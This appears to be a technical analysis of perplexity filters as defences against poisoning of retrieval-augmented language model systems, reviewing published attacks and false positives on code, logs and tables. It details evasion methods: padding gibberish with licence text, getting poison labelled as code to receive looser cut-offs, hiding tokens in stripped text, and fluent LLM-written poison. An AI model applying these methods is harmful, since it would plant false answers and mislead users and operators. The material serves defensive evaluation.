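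The sequences were ungrammatical, so the researchers tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter as a defence on two million tweeted sentences. The table shows how much real text the filter had to discard to remove 80% of the poison. It includes three versions that the attacker adapted to read more naturally, two by inserting "and" between words and one by building the sequences from phrases already in the collection.

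| Attack | Real text discarded |
|---|---|
| Not adapted | 20% |
| "And" inserted, words next to the invented word left free | 50% |
| "And" inserted, including next to the invented word | 66% |
| Existing phrases | 70% |

A cut-off at the median perplexity discarded half of the real text. It stopped most of the unadapted attacks, because more than half of the invented words then appeared too rarely to get a vector. But the version of the attack built from existing phrases still worked. Its invented words were typically the target's second-closest neighbour after filtering, compared with the closest before.

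Filtering out even the unadapted attack meant losing many legitimate tweets, because tweets are short and informal and often score as high as the poison did. Zhong and colleagues later found that GPT-2 separated HotFlip passages from Wikipedia almost perfectly, so the 20% figure is probably too pessimistic for an encyclopaedia, but it may be closer to the truth for chat messages or support tickets.

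### One-sided and two-sided cut-offs

All the perplexity cut-offs so far flag only high scores. Since LLM-written poison often scores lower than clean text, a filter could also flag passages with very low scores. RAGuard's difference test is two-sided for another reason. The gibberish can be in either half of a passage, so a large difference in either direction suggests the same kind of poison. With perplexity itself, the passages that score very low are quite different from those that score very high, and include licences and standard clauses.

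*Beyond Explicit Refusals* shows why a low cut-off is hard to use. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, its poison had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for clean text, and the AUC was 0.197. Reversing the test to flag low perplexity would raise the AUC to 0.803. Even then, about 20% of clean passages score below a typical poison passage, so a low cut-off that caught half of the poison would flag roughly a fifth of the clean text. The paper warns that the clean passages flagged would be the most reliable ones.

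Whether poison scores higher or lower than clean text also depends on the collection. The same attack gave an AUC of 0.760 on HotpotQA, where the poison tends to score higher, and close to 0.5 on Natural Questions. A two-sided filter that cuts a few per cent from each tail would probably catch very little of the poison on any of the three collections. Wu and colleagues compared each of their poison passages with the nine clean passages most relevant to the same claim, which a filter would have to distinguish from the poison. Their AUC was 0.23, although it isn't clear which model produced the scores.

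Adding a lower cut-off also uses part of the error budget. If the operator tolerates 2.5% in total and gives each tail 1.25%, the upper cut-off rises. Gibberish with a perplexity in the thousands would still exceed it, but some mixed passages would not. A lower cut-off could help mainly by catching repetition, since *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that repeating a malicious text brought its perplexity below the clean average. Counting repeated phrases would catch repetition more directly and leave the whole budget for the upper tail.

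## Legitimate documents that score like gibberish

When a filter is set to a 2.5% false positive rate, the clean passages it flags tend to come from a few kinds of document, because some legitimate writing is almost as hard for a language model to predict as HotFlip's output. Most tests of perplexity filters can't show this because their clean text is encyclopaedia articles and other prose.

Published averages for clean text don't help much either. *RAGPart & RAGMask* reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 143 for both Natural Questions and FiQA, the finance forum where clean text can score worse than poisoned text. Two such different collections are unlikely to have the same average, so one figure may be a copy of the other. Even if both are right, an average doesn't show the highest-scoring few per cent of documents, which is where false positives come from.

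### Why honest text can be hard to predict

Some strings are too arbitrary for any scoring model to predict. A Git commit identifier, which labels one saved version of a program, has 40 characters with 16 equally likely values each. Its total NLL averages at least 40 × ln 16, or 110.9, however good the model is. If the tokenizer splits it into 24 tokens, that minimum is 4.6 per token, a perplexity of about 100. Part numbers, serial numbers and order references have a similar floor, and rare surnames come close to it. A stronger scoring model can lower the score of unusual prose, but it can't bring these strings below their floor.

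In source code, a model can easily predict closing brackets and keywords, but not the name a programmer gives to a new variable. GPT-2's tokenizer also turns most of the spaces in an indented line into separate tokens, which are easy to predict, so deeply indented code may have lower perplexity than compact code that does the same thing.

Stack traces (lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) contain file paths and line numbers that the model can't predict. Logs and configuration files are similar, but they repeat a pattern. After a few lines of a log, the model can predict the date and the server's name, and only the changing values still have high NLLs. Splitting a long log into chunks removes this context, so the first lines of every chunk have high NLLs again.

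Tables and product lists lack the grammar that makes prose predictable. When a program flattens a table into text, the result may read "K-220 82 91 14.6 K-340 86 94 16.1", with the column headings in another chunk. Navigation menus left over from web scraping are also strings of unconnected labels, though the most common menus appear on so many sites that the model may have learned them.

Scanning errors, such as "rnodern" for "modern", raise the perplexity of ordinary prose. A scanner that misreads one character in 50 damages about one five-letter word in ten. Suppose each intact word is one token with an NLL of 3, and each damaged word becomes three tokens with an NLL of 7 each. A 100-word passage then has 120 tokens with an average NLL of 4 and a perplexity of 55, compared with 20 for a clean copy. The earlier example passage, with 20 gibberish tokens and 100 fluent ones, had the same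 perplexity of 55.

Specialist notation also breaks into fragments. A tokenizer may need a dozen tokens for "2-(4-isobutylphenyl)propanoic acid", the chemical name of ibuprofen, and the section numbers in a legal citation are nearly arbitrary. Forum slang has irregular spelling, and some of it didn't exist when the model was trained.

Text in a language that the scoring model was barely trained on can have either high or low perplexity. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet, so GPT-2 splits its words into fragments, most of them hard to predict. Hindi characters usually become two tokens each, and the first is nearly always one of the same few. If the first has an NLL of 0.3 and the second 3.5, the average is 1.9 and the perplexity is only 6.7, even though GPT-2 has learned almost no Hindi.

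### Text that scores very low

Licences, standard contract clauses and form letters have low perplexity because they, or close variants, appear many times in the scoring model's training data. Templates also contain repeated text, which lowers their perplexity further.

This text is useful to an attacker as padding. In the earlier example, 20 gibberish tokens with an NLL of 9 needed 55 tokens of ordinary prose to get past a perplexity cut-off of 100. If licence text has an NLL of 0.5 per token, 22 tokens are enough. A licence notice at the top of a source file would also look normal to a person checking the file. The padding may weaken the passage's match to the target question, though probably not by much if the notice is short.

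### What web-crawl filters found

Developers of language models faced this problem before anyone used perplexity to filter out poisoned passages in retrieval. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) wanted to extract good training text from a web crawl. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the previous four, then divided the web pages in that language into three equal parts by perplexity.

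News reports and other well-written pages had low perplexity. Lists of keywords had high perplexity, but so did valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues decided not to remove any text based on perplexity, because some high-perplexity text could be useful for specific applications.

English word vectors trained on the low-perplexity part scored 77.9 on an analogy test, compared with 62.0 for those trained on the high-perplexity part. For Polish, the scores were 65.3 and 59.9. High-perplexity text was therefore worse training material on average, but still useful. Discarding it could matter more in retrieval, where a rejected forum post may be the only passage that answers a question.

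Wenzek and colleagues' results are from 2019. A model trained only on Wikipedia probably penalises informal writing more than GPT-2 does, since GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages. Many later projects have instead used classifiers trained on examples of good pages, so what they reject depends on the examples chosen. But the 2019 findings still apply to any filter whose scoring model was trained on little text like the collection's.

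CCNet sets a separate perplexity cut-off for each language, because perplexities were tightly grouped in some languages and widely spread in others. It attributes this mainly to the size of the Wikipedia used to train each language's scoring model, not to the quality of the web pages. The English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one. A single cut-off for all languages could therefore remove more text in one language simply because the scoring model was trained on less of it.

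### What prompt filters found

The first detailed evidence on GPT-2 perplexity comes from work on chatbot prompts. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared 1,407 machine-generated attacks, each a harmful request followed by optimised gibberish, with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including 10,000 about Python code. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that could plausibly work scored above 200.

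Alon and Kamfonas found that some ordinary prompts had perplexity scores ten times as high as the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases containing program code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. They concluded that false positives were a serious problem for a plain perplexity filter. They plotted the scores of each set of prompts but didn't report a false positive rate for each type, so it isn't clear how often the filter would wrongly flag code.

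Their remedy was a classifier that used both perplexity and length, since the attacks were long and many of the high-perplexity ordinary prompts were short. It scored 94.2% on F2, a measure that combines detections and false alarms but gives detections more weight, compared with 87.2% for a single perplexity cut-off of 1,000. This would help a retrieval filter with titles and one-line records, but less with code and tables, because most systems cut all documents into chunks of similar length.

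Their data also contained one-token prompts, such as "389" and "yes", whose perplexity was undefined because there was no earlier token to predict them from. In most programming languages, comparing an undefined number with a cut-off gives "false", so the filter would let these texts through without warning. A product database with one-word entries could contain many such texts.

Later work has done more to improve detection than to measure how often filters flag legitimate documents. Shi and colleagues note that there may be no single cut-off or window length that suits every subject. The clean emails in their tests of defences were 1,000 spam messages, so their low false positive rates are weak evidence that filters would rarely flag code or tables.

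### One cut-off for prose and code

A hypothetical company collection contains 100,000 passages, 80% prose and 20% code. The distributions below are invented but plausible bell curves of average NLL, one for each type. A perplexity cut-off of 138 flags 2.5% of the whole collection.

| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean of the average NLL | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.8 |
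| Median perplexity | 24.5 | 54.6 |
| Passages flagged at 138 | 22 | 2,476 |
| False positive rate | 0.03% | 12.4% |

The filter flags 2,498 clean passages, as the operator intended, but 99% of them are code. It removes about one code passage in eight and almost no prose. A programmer who asks about an error message may find the relevant file missing.

The simplest remedy would be one lenient cut-off for all documents. Raising it to 262 would lower the false positive rate for code to 2.5%, and the filter would flag almost no prose. However, more mixed passages would get through, so the choice depends on how much the operator relies on the filter to catch them.

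### Poison in code collections

Code also makes poison harder to find. *DRAINCODE* (2026) attacks programming assistants that retrieve example code, making them write long answers that waste time and electricity. Its optimised text is as odd as HotFlip's. For example, one planted comment includes "avec CallTEST six timeRECT". Yet perplexity had an AUC of only 0.41 on the RepoEval code collection and 0.58 on the Odex collection.

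*DRAINCODE* attributes this to the large blocks of normal code around the planted text, which dilute its effect on the average. The wide spread of scores among clean code probably contributes too. The AUCs should be read with some caution, because the precision, recall and accuracy reported for different detectors on RepoEval can't all come from the same test set. Even so, the AUCs are far from GPT-2's near-perfect separation of HotFlip passages from Wikipedia.

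CodeBERT, a model for code, did better after the researchers trained it to detect the poison, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78. But it processes only 512 tokens at a time, so it can miss text planted further down a long file. It may also do worse against an attack unlike those in its training examples.

Other attacks on code retrieval contain no gibberish. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) take a working function whose security flaw has already been fixed, insert a flaw of their choice, and add comments claiming that the code is safe. They planted 85 such functions, one for each programming task, in a collection of about 12,000. Every one reached the top three results for its task, and 80 to 93% of the attacks, depending on the model, made the assistant reproduce the chosen flaw. Changing a few lines and comments in a normal function is unlikely to alter its perplexity much,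 so a filter that caught the poisoned versions would probably flag many legitimate functions too.

An attacker may not need to write anything. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) planted real code with known flaws. With one such example in the collection, about 48% of the code that the model CodeLlama wrote was vulnerable. The planted code can't account for all of these flaws, since models also write vulnerable code without retrieval. But because ordinary programmers wrote the planted code, a filter that measures how natural text looks can't detect it.

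None of these experiments measured false positives by document type on a company's working collection of prose, code, logs and tables, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. The 12.4% in the example above could be too high or too low.

### Separate cut-offs, and poison labelled as code

The obvious remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each type, using a sample of that type. In the mixed collection, flagging 2.5% of the clean passages of each type requires perplexity cut-offs of 65 for prose and 262 for code. The filter still flags 2,500 clean passages, but now 2,000 are prose and 500 are code.

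This depends on labelling the passages correctly. Suppose the operator's classifier mistakes 5% of the 20,000 code passages for prose. The stricter prose cut-off flags 41% of those 1,000 passages, or about 411. The code cut-off flags another 475 of the remaining 19,000, so the small labelling error nearly doubles the false positives on code.

"Code" may also be too broad a type. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) used perplexity for a different task, telling code written by language models from code written by people. It reports an AUC of 0.91 for C and C++, but finds the method unsuitable for higher-level languages and short snippets. Separate cut-offs for Python, C and configuration files might be fairer, but each needs its own sample. If a type has only 300 passages, seven or eight will score above a 2.5% cut-off, which is too few to set the cut-off precisely.

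A more serious weakness is that an attacker can choose the type with the loosest cut-off. The table shows how much gibberish fits into a 120-token passage under each cut-off, assuming fluent tokens have an NLL of 3 and gibberish tokens 9.

| Cut-off | Perplexity | Gibberish tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 65 | 23 |
| Whole collection | 138 | 38 |
| Code only | 262 | 51 |

Getting the passage labelled as code raises the attacker's allowance from 23 tokens to 51. Zhong and colleagues' passages were 50 tokens long, so this is enough for a whole optimised passage and some readable misinformation. A licence notice in the same file would make room for more.

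An attacker can often get a passage labeled as code easily, because many systems would infer its type from its file name or contents, and the attacker controls both. The attacker could put a false statement in a comment and surround it with a few lines of real code. Comments are also part of the answering model's input, so the statement could still influence an answer to an ordinary question.

An operator can reduce this risk by assigning each document's type by its source. For example, only files from the company's code repository would get the code cut-off. An attacker would then need write access to the repository to get that cut-off, and anything they posted to a wiki would face the prose cut-off even if it looked like code.

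### A scoring model for each type

A model trained on code should predict legitimate code much better than GPT-2 does, and so give it lower perplexity. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* on training data for code models, where attackers plant a "trigger" that later makes the model misbehave. The researchers trained a simple language model on a small set of clean code. Planted triggers, such as a line that can never run, raised the perplexity of the code as a whole.

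Finding the individual triggers was harder. An existing method for prose flags any word whose deletion lowers the perplexity. In Sun and colleagues' example, it flagged the ordinary C terms "static" and "uint8_t" but nothing in the planted line. Their own method adds up the effect of deleting each token across all the samples, then discards every sample that contains a suspicious token. It caught all the poison in 20 tests, but flagged an average of 8.3% of the clean samples. It also relies on the same trigger recurring in many samples, whereas an attacker targeting retrieval may plant only one file.

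*Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) scores training code line by line, which suits code better than a fixed window of tokens. It reports an AUC of 0.80 for separating poisoned code from clean code, a clear improvement on older methods. That may still be too weak for a filter that deletes files. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the filter would catch about 22% of the poisoned code at a false positive rate of 2.5%.

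A suitable scoring model therefore helps, mainly by reducing false positives. The filter still needs separate cut-offs, since scores from different models aren't comparable. If the code model scores attackers' text more leniently, they also have another reason to get it labelled as code.

### Cleaning the text before scoring

Cleaning removes harmless text that raises a document's score. Wenzek and colleagues deleted paragraphs that appeared on more than one page, which removed many navigation menus, cookie notices and blocks of contact details. Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of their crawl, so deleting them can change a collection substantially. An operator could also remove web addresses and long identifiers, and correct common scanning errors.

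The same procedure can delete useful text from a technical collection. To find near-copies, Wenzek and colleagues ignored capitals and punctuation and replaced every digit with a zero. Two instructions that read "Tighten to 25 Nm" and "Tighten to 30 Nm" would therefore count as the same paragraph, and the procedure would delete one of them. For parts lists and manuals, the operator should keep the digits when comparing paragraphs.

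If the filter scores a cleaned copy of a document but the system indexes the original, an attacker can hide optimised tokens in text that the cleaning removes, such as a long web address. Indexing the cleaned copy prevents this, but users can then no longer search for the identifiers that the cleaning removed. A compromise is to remove text before scoring only if neither the retriever nor the answering model will receive it.

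### Exempting trusted sources

An operator could skip the filter for sources such as the company's own code repository or its official manuals. This would remove most of the false positives in the mixed collection with almost no downside. It is reasonable where few people can write to the source and someone reviews each change.

Exempting trusted sources from the filter is dangerous because they often contain text from elsewhere. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the victim's system but publishes poisoned code in a public repository or dataset that the victim later copies. A company repository may likewise include outside libraries, and a folder of manuals may include files from suppliers. The exemption should therefore depend on who wrote the text, which is harder to record than where it is stored.

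### Ranking down instead of removing

The operator can also keep flagged passages but rank them below all the unflagged ones. This often has the same effect on the answer as removing them. If the system fetches 15 passages and the answering model receives only the top five, it gets the same five either way whenever at least five of the 15 are unflagged. A legitimate code file that originally ranked first would be left out if the filter flagged it.

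Removing flagged passages and ranking them lower give different results when fewer than five unflagged passages remain, which is most likely when a question retrieves mostly code or logs. Ranking them lower still lets the model read some of them, so a programmer may get an answer. But the flagged passages may include poison, and a poisoned passage that an attacker has optimised for the question will usually match it better than the others do.

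## Testing the filter on fluent poison

A perplexity filter wrongly removes clean text that its scoring model scores as improbable and lets through poison that the model scores as probable. An attacker can get such poison by asking a large language model to write a short paragraph, and in most published tests the filter does little to stop it.

### Why LLM-written poison passes

HotFlip searches for tokens that push a passage into the top results. An attacker who knows the target question rarely needs that search, because a retriever is designed to return text on the question's subject, whether or not the text is true. Copying the question into the passage helps but isn't essential. When *Beyond Explicit Refusals* left the question out of its poisoned passages on HotpotQA, 71.0% still reached the top five, compared with 98.7% with it. When Wu and colleagues put search phrases at the start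 of their ADMIT passages, 98% reached the top five with the fine-tuned Contriever, compared with 84% without the phrases.

The prose itself scores well because a language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability. Suppose a model gives four possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If it picks words at those rates, their average NLL is 1.21, a perplexity of 3.4. If it always picks the most likely word, the perplexity is 2. A person who uses the four words equally often writes no worse, but their word choices are less predictable to the model, so their average NLL is 1.56, a perplexity of 4.8.

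The filter's scoring model is usually not the one that wrote the poison, but this has a limited effect because most language models learn from similar text. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) scored 500 documents with both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B and found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of scores, where 1 means identical order.

That leaves the false statement, to which the scoring model may assign a low probability, but it is only a small part of the passage. For example, in a 60-token passage with an average NLL of 3, replacing a one-token true answer that has an NLL of 2 with a one-token false answer that has an NLL of 8 would raise the total from 180 to 186 and the average from 3 to 3.1. The perplexity would rise from about 20 to 22. To exceed a cut-off of 100, the passage would need 17 such tokens. Repeating the false answer adds little, because the model gives a name a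 higher probability once it has appeared. The same change in a 15-token passage would raise the perplexity from 20 to 30, but short clean texts vary by more than that.

Often the false answer does not raise a passage's perplexity. A small model probably finds March 2016 and April 2015 about equally hard to predict as the release date of the iPhone SE. Poison also works best on obscure facts like this one. Wu and colleagues found that their attack succeeded on 52% of claims when the answering model already knew the truth and the retrieved evidence agreed, but on 98% when neither could settle the claim. The scoring model and the answering model are different, but an obscure fact is likely to be obscure to both.

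An attacker can also lower the score further by repeating text.

### PoisonedRAG's test

Zou and colleagues scored every clean text in their collection and every poison passage they had made, then plotted the detection rate against the false positive rate. On Natural Questions, any cut-off that caught most of the poison also flagged a large share of the clean text.

Their explanation is that both parts of a black-box passage are normal text, since GPT-4 wrote the answer part and the rest is the target question. The white-box passages, which begin with optimised tokens, had only a slightly higher AUC. They conclude that optimisation affects the text's quality only slightly.

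The explanation for the black-box passages is convincing, but the white-box result is harder to accept. If a passage has 12 gibberish tokens with an NLL of 9 each and 40 tokens of prose with an NLL of 3 each, its perplexity is about 80, compared with 20 for the prose alone. Some of the optimised tokens are ordinary words, which would reduce the difference, but the passage's perplexity under a language model should still be noticeably higher. Zou and colleagues name only a tokenizer as the source of their perplexity scores, so the scores may not have measured word order at all.

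Other measurements of PoisonedRAG passages look very different. When Qian re-ran the attack on Natural Questions, the poisoned passages had a mean GPT-2 perplexity of 412.6, against 28.4 for clean passages. Qian probably used the white-box version, because 412.6 is much too high for a question followed by GPT-4's prose. Kumar and Sahaym's whole-passage filter also caught most of their PoisonedRAG passages, though it caught far fewer after padding with clean sentences. So a claim that a filter stops PoisonedRAG means little without the attack version, passage length and scoring model.

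### ADMIT's test

Wu and colleagues took 100 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets and mixed one poison passage per claim with the nine most relevant clean ones, giving 100 poison and 900 clean passages per dataset. The filter's AUC was 0.23, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. At one cut-off, it flagged over 60% of the clean passages and under 20% of the poison.

This comparison is fairer than PoisonedRAG's for a filter that runs at question time, because such a filter never sees most of the collection. The clean passages came from encyclopaedia articles, scientific abstracts and medical sources, which contain plenty of names and technical terms. The poison often imitates a news report. One passage cites a fictitious Reuters story about film-makers digitally placing Leonardo DiCaprio's face over another actor's in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The claim is absurd, but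 the sentences are short and conventional, and nearly every phrase could appear in a real news story.

As with PoisonedRAG, the named tool is a tokenizer, so the exact AUC needs to be measured again with a real scoring model. The direction of the result is still plausible, though, and doesn't depend only on perplexity. Wu and colleagues also gave 500 poison and 500 clean passages from each dataset to a classifier trained on real and fake news, and it labelled nearly all of the poison as real. They also measured word overlap between pairs of retrieved passages, on the theory that planted passages would stand out, but pairs of poison passages were at least as similar as pairs of clean ones.

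For 65 of 100 claims, GPT-4o produced a passage that passed the attacker's own check within five attempts, at an average cost of 1.3 cents.

### The soft-failure study and a puzzling AUC

The attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* makes a system give fluent but empty answers, for example by leading the answering model to treat sources as conflicting. The paper's perplexity test is the most useful of the three because it names the scoring model, Llama-2-7B, and reports the spread of the scores.

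| Collection | Clean passages | Poison passages | Clean mean | Poison mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 495 | 275 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 477 | 236 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 488 | 275 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

In the HotpotQA row, the mean perplexity of poison is slightly below that of clean text, but the AUC of 0.760 means that poison usually scores higher. The paper doesn't explain this, but both figures can be right if a few clean passages have very high perplexity. Suppose four clean passages score 10 and a fifth scores 26.5, so their mean is 13.3, and every poison passage scores 13.1. The poison then outscores four of the five clean passages, and the AUC is 0.8. The same skew explains the Natural Questions row, where the clean mean is more than twice the poison mean but the AUC is close to guessing.

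The example also shows why 0.760 is less encouraging than it sounds. The filter catches poison in the example only if the cut-off is below 13.1, and it then also flags the clean passage at 26.5. In the real data, about 24% of clean passages score above a typical poison passage, so a filter that caught half of the poison would flag very roughly a quarter of the clean text. A false positive rate of 2.5% would require a much higher cut-off, and probably almost no poison would score above it.

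### Why reversing the cut-off removes good text

By the earlier estimate, flagging passages with low perplexity on FiQA would remove about a fifth of the clean passages to catch half of the poison. The clean passages lost would also tend to be the more useful ones. Conventional, well-edited text gets low perplexity, so the filter would remove clear definitions and standard explanations and keep rambling forum posts. A user who asks what an index fund is would lose the kind of passage most likely to answer the question.

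A filter that removes low-perplexity passages would also remove legitimate text that people wrote with a language model's help, which is now common in company documents. Such text has the same low perplexity as LLM-written poison because a language model helped write it too.

The reversed filter wouldn't work on the other two collections. Its AUC would be 0.45 on Natural Questions and 0.24 on HotpotQA, both worse than guessing. An operator would need labelled examples of poisoned passages from their own collection to know which way to set the filter, and the right direction could change if attackers switched to another model.

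The poison's scores are distinctive only in how close together they are. On FiQA their standard deviation was 1.9, compared with 13.9 for clean text. A filter could flag only scores in a narrow band around 12, but it would also flag many ordinary passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the band fits only the models that wrote this poison and the model that scored it.

### Attacks that allow for the filter

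The attacks described so far are fluent because a language model wrote them, without any attempt to get past a perplexity filter. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) did plan for one in *Adversarial Decoding*. They wanted readable passages that a retriever would fetch for a whole class of queries, such as all those containing a particular word, which is harder than getting one known question answered wrongly. Ordinary GPT-4o text failed at this, so on-topic prose isn't always enough. Their passages reached the top five for 46.0% of queries with Contriever and for about 20% with two stronger retrievers.

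One filter measured each text's perplexity with Llama-2-7B, and the other asked GPT-4o to rate its readability from 0 to 5. The table shows how much clean MS MARCO text each filter removed when it caught 80% of the poisoned passages. BEAST, the comparison attack, produces text that is probable word by word but makes little sense.

| Attack | Clean text lost, perplexity | Clean text lost, readability rating |
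|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

GPT-4o easily recognised the BEAST passages as nonsense, so low perplexity alone doesn't get text past a readability check. But that check was nearly useless against passages from Adversarial Decoding, which was designed with such checks in mind. Perplexity was the better filter against those passages, though losing 16.7% of clean text would mean discarding about 1.5 million of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages.

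All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of documents out of 30, so the clean sample may have been that small. If it was, 16.7% is five documents, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 35%. The results date from 2024, and a newer model might rate readability better, but an attacker could use a newer model too.

Qian tested a more recent attack that kept its passages' GPT-2 perplexity below 50. On Natural Questions, the poisoned passages averaged 32.4, close to the clean mean of 28.4, and a perplexity filter with a cut-off of 50 flagged 8.7% of them. The defences Qian tested caught 8.7% to 34.2% of this attack's passages, compared with 67% to 94% of Zhong and colleagues' token-optimised passages. The 34.2% came from trained detectors, including a simplified version of Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard.

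The filter flagged 8.7% of the poison passages, less than twice the rate for clean ones. The 95th percentile for clean passages was 48.6, so a cut-off of 50 flags slightly less than 5% of them. The filter flagged any poison only because Qian rescored the passages with separate software, which handled details such as tokenization and passage boundaries differently. An attacker who scored passages exactly as the defender does could have reduced the 8.7% to zero.

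The 8.7% flag rate may instead show the effect of changing the scoring model. Qian also reports that 91.3% of the accepted documents stayed below a corresponding limit under Llama-2-7B. The remaining 8.7% equals the share that the filter flagged, so both numbers may come from one measurement. If so, the result suggests that switching from GPT-2 to a model the attacker is less likely to expect would catch only about one passage in eleven.

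The retrieval results have a similar problem. The optimised documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions before Qian added the false claim, and for exactly 84.6% afterwards, with either of two wordings. But after a similar addition, only 38.2% of the unoptimised documents were in the top ten. Adding a sentence changes a passage's vector, so Qian may have measured retrieval once and reused the number. The share of wrong answers is a safer measure of how well the attack worked.

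People did only a little better than the filter. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents, 150 of each type. They found 83.3% of Zhong and colleagues' passages suspicious, 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG passages, 14.7% of Qian's (22 documents) and 7.3% of the clean ones (11 documents). Chance could just about explain the difference between the last two. The annotators knew to look for something odd, and someone skimming a company wiki would probably notice less.

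### What the filter still costs an attacker

A filter that misses every fluent poisoned passage could still be useful if fluent attacks were much weaker than non-fluent ones. The evidence on whether they are weaker varies with the attacker's goal.

When an attacker targets a single known question, making the poisoned passage fluent barely lowers the attack's success rate. PoisonedRAG's two versions can be compared directly because their passages differ only in the opening. The table shows Zou and colleagues' success rates with PaLM 2 on the original questions and after GPT-4 had reworded them.

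| Collection | Optimised opening | Copied question | Optimised, reworded | Copied, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 97% | 93% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 94% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 90% | 91% | 81% | 79% |

The fluent version did as well or better on all three collections with the original questions. Rewording the questions hurt it more on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, because the copied question no longer matched exactly, but it still succeeded at least 79% of the time.

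An attacker who does optimise tokens loses slightly more effectiveness when perplexity is limited. Qian ran the same attack on Natural Questions with three limits on perplexity. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the system's reply endorsed the false answer.

| Highest perplexity allowed | Mean perplexity | In the top ten | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
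| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

A defender could force the attacker from the second row to the third by lowering the cut-off from 50 to 30. That would reduce successful attacks by about eight percentage points. But clean passages average 28.4, so the filter would then flag between a third and a half of clean text, up from just under 5%, which very few operators would accept.

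Comparing different attacks gives a similar result. Qian re-ran Joint-GCG, which optimises text for the retriever and the answering model together, without regard to fluency. It succeeded on 62.8% of questions, compared with 57.5% for Qian's own attack. A filter with a cut-off of 50 flagged 94.2% of the Joint-GCG passages. If flagged passages are as effective as the rest, Joint-GCG would succeed on about 3.6% of questions after filtering, and Qian's attack on about 52%. The fluent attack is therefore around five percentage points less successful without a filter but nearly fifty points more successful with one, so any attacker who suspects a filter will choose fluent text.

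Qian's attack also takes about 15 minutes of computing time per passage, and the attacker needs the parameters of some retriever, though not necessarily the one under attack. Passages made for Contriever reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions on five other retrievers, whereas HotFlip passages hardly transfer at all. Qian's passages probably transfer because fluent, on-topic text is relevant to any retriever. But ADMIT's passages cost about a cent each and need no access to a retriever, so an attacker with one question in mind can avoid the long computation too.

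The filter hinders attackers more when they want a few passages to affect many unrelated questions. In the Quora comparison, the more natural passages reached the top ten much less often than HotFlip's. The Adversarial Decoding results also show that it is hard to write one readable passage for a broad class of queries, although that study has no version without the readability requirement for comparison. Schuster and colleagues' adapted attacks on word embeddings show that broad attacks can also survive a filter.

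A perplexity filter therefore offers very little protection for questions that an attacker targets, such as which company is about to go bankrupt or whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. Wrong answers to these questions are likely to do the most harm.

### A minimum test set

Even a high detection rate on token-optimised passages is not a reliable basis for choosing a filter. The table gives a small test set that covers the known ways a filter fails. The numbers are a compromise between precision and the work of making the passages.

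| Passages | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Token-optimised | 50 | Whether the filter works at all |
| Mixed, half of them padded to normal length | 100 | How much fluent text hides the gibberish |
| LLM-written, with the target question copied in | 100 | Performance on the attack that most papers test |
| LLM-written, without the question | 100 | Performance on ordinary false prose |
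| From a published attack that allows for filters | 100 | Performance against an informed attacker |
| LLM-written and true | 100 | Whether the filter reacts to falsehood or only to style |
| Clean, fetched for past questions | 1,000 | The false positive rate for each document type |

The true passages are easy to leave out, and few of the studies so far included any. For each LLM-written poison passage, the tester has the same model write a passage of about the same length that gives the correct answer. If the filter gives both groups similar scores, it catches any poison by its style and will flag accurate AI-written documents just as often. With perplexity, the scores should differ by about as much as the 20 and 22 in the earlier example.

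At least three models should write the fluent passages, because results for one model may not apply to another. Wu and colleagues found that different models wrote false passages in very different styles, from official statements to conspiracy theories. The scoring model should not write any of the passages, because it would rate its own writing as unusually fluent.

Each poison passage should belong to a different question. Five passages written for one question tend to resemble each other, so 500 passages for 100 questions are much less informative than 500 passages for 500 questions. If a filter flags nine of 100 separate passages, its true detection rate is between about 4% and 16%. That range is narrow enough to show that the filter is failing, but too wide to choose between filters that catch 9% and 12%. If the filter flags all 50 token-optimised passages, its true detection rate for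 that type is at least 93%.

Before scoring the filter, the tester should check that each poison passage works on the system without it. A passage that the retriever never fetches, or that doesn't change the model's answer, is harmless, and catching it shouldn't count in the filter's favour. This check matters most for rewritten poison, such as the human-rewritten passages in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

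The poison and clean passages should also have similar lengths, or the tester should report results for each length separately. Otherwise the filter may appear to detect poison when it is only detecting short passages.

The tester has to fix the cut-off from clean text before looking at any poison scores. Choosing it afterwards to suit the poison makes any filter look better than it will be in use. AUC is still worth reporting, but the HotpotQA result shows that a filter with a fairly good AUC can detect almost no poison at a tolerable false positive rate.

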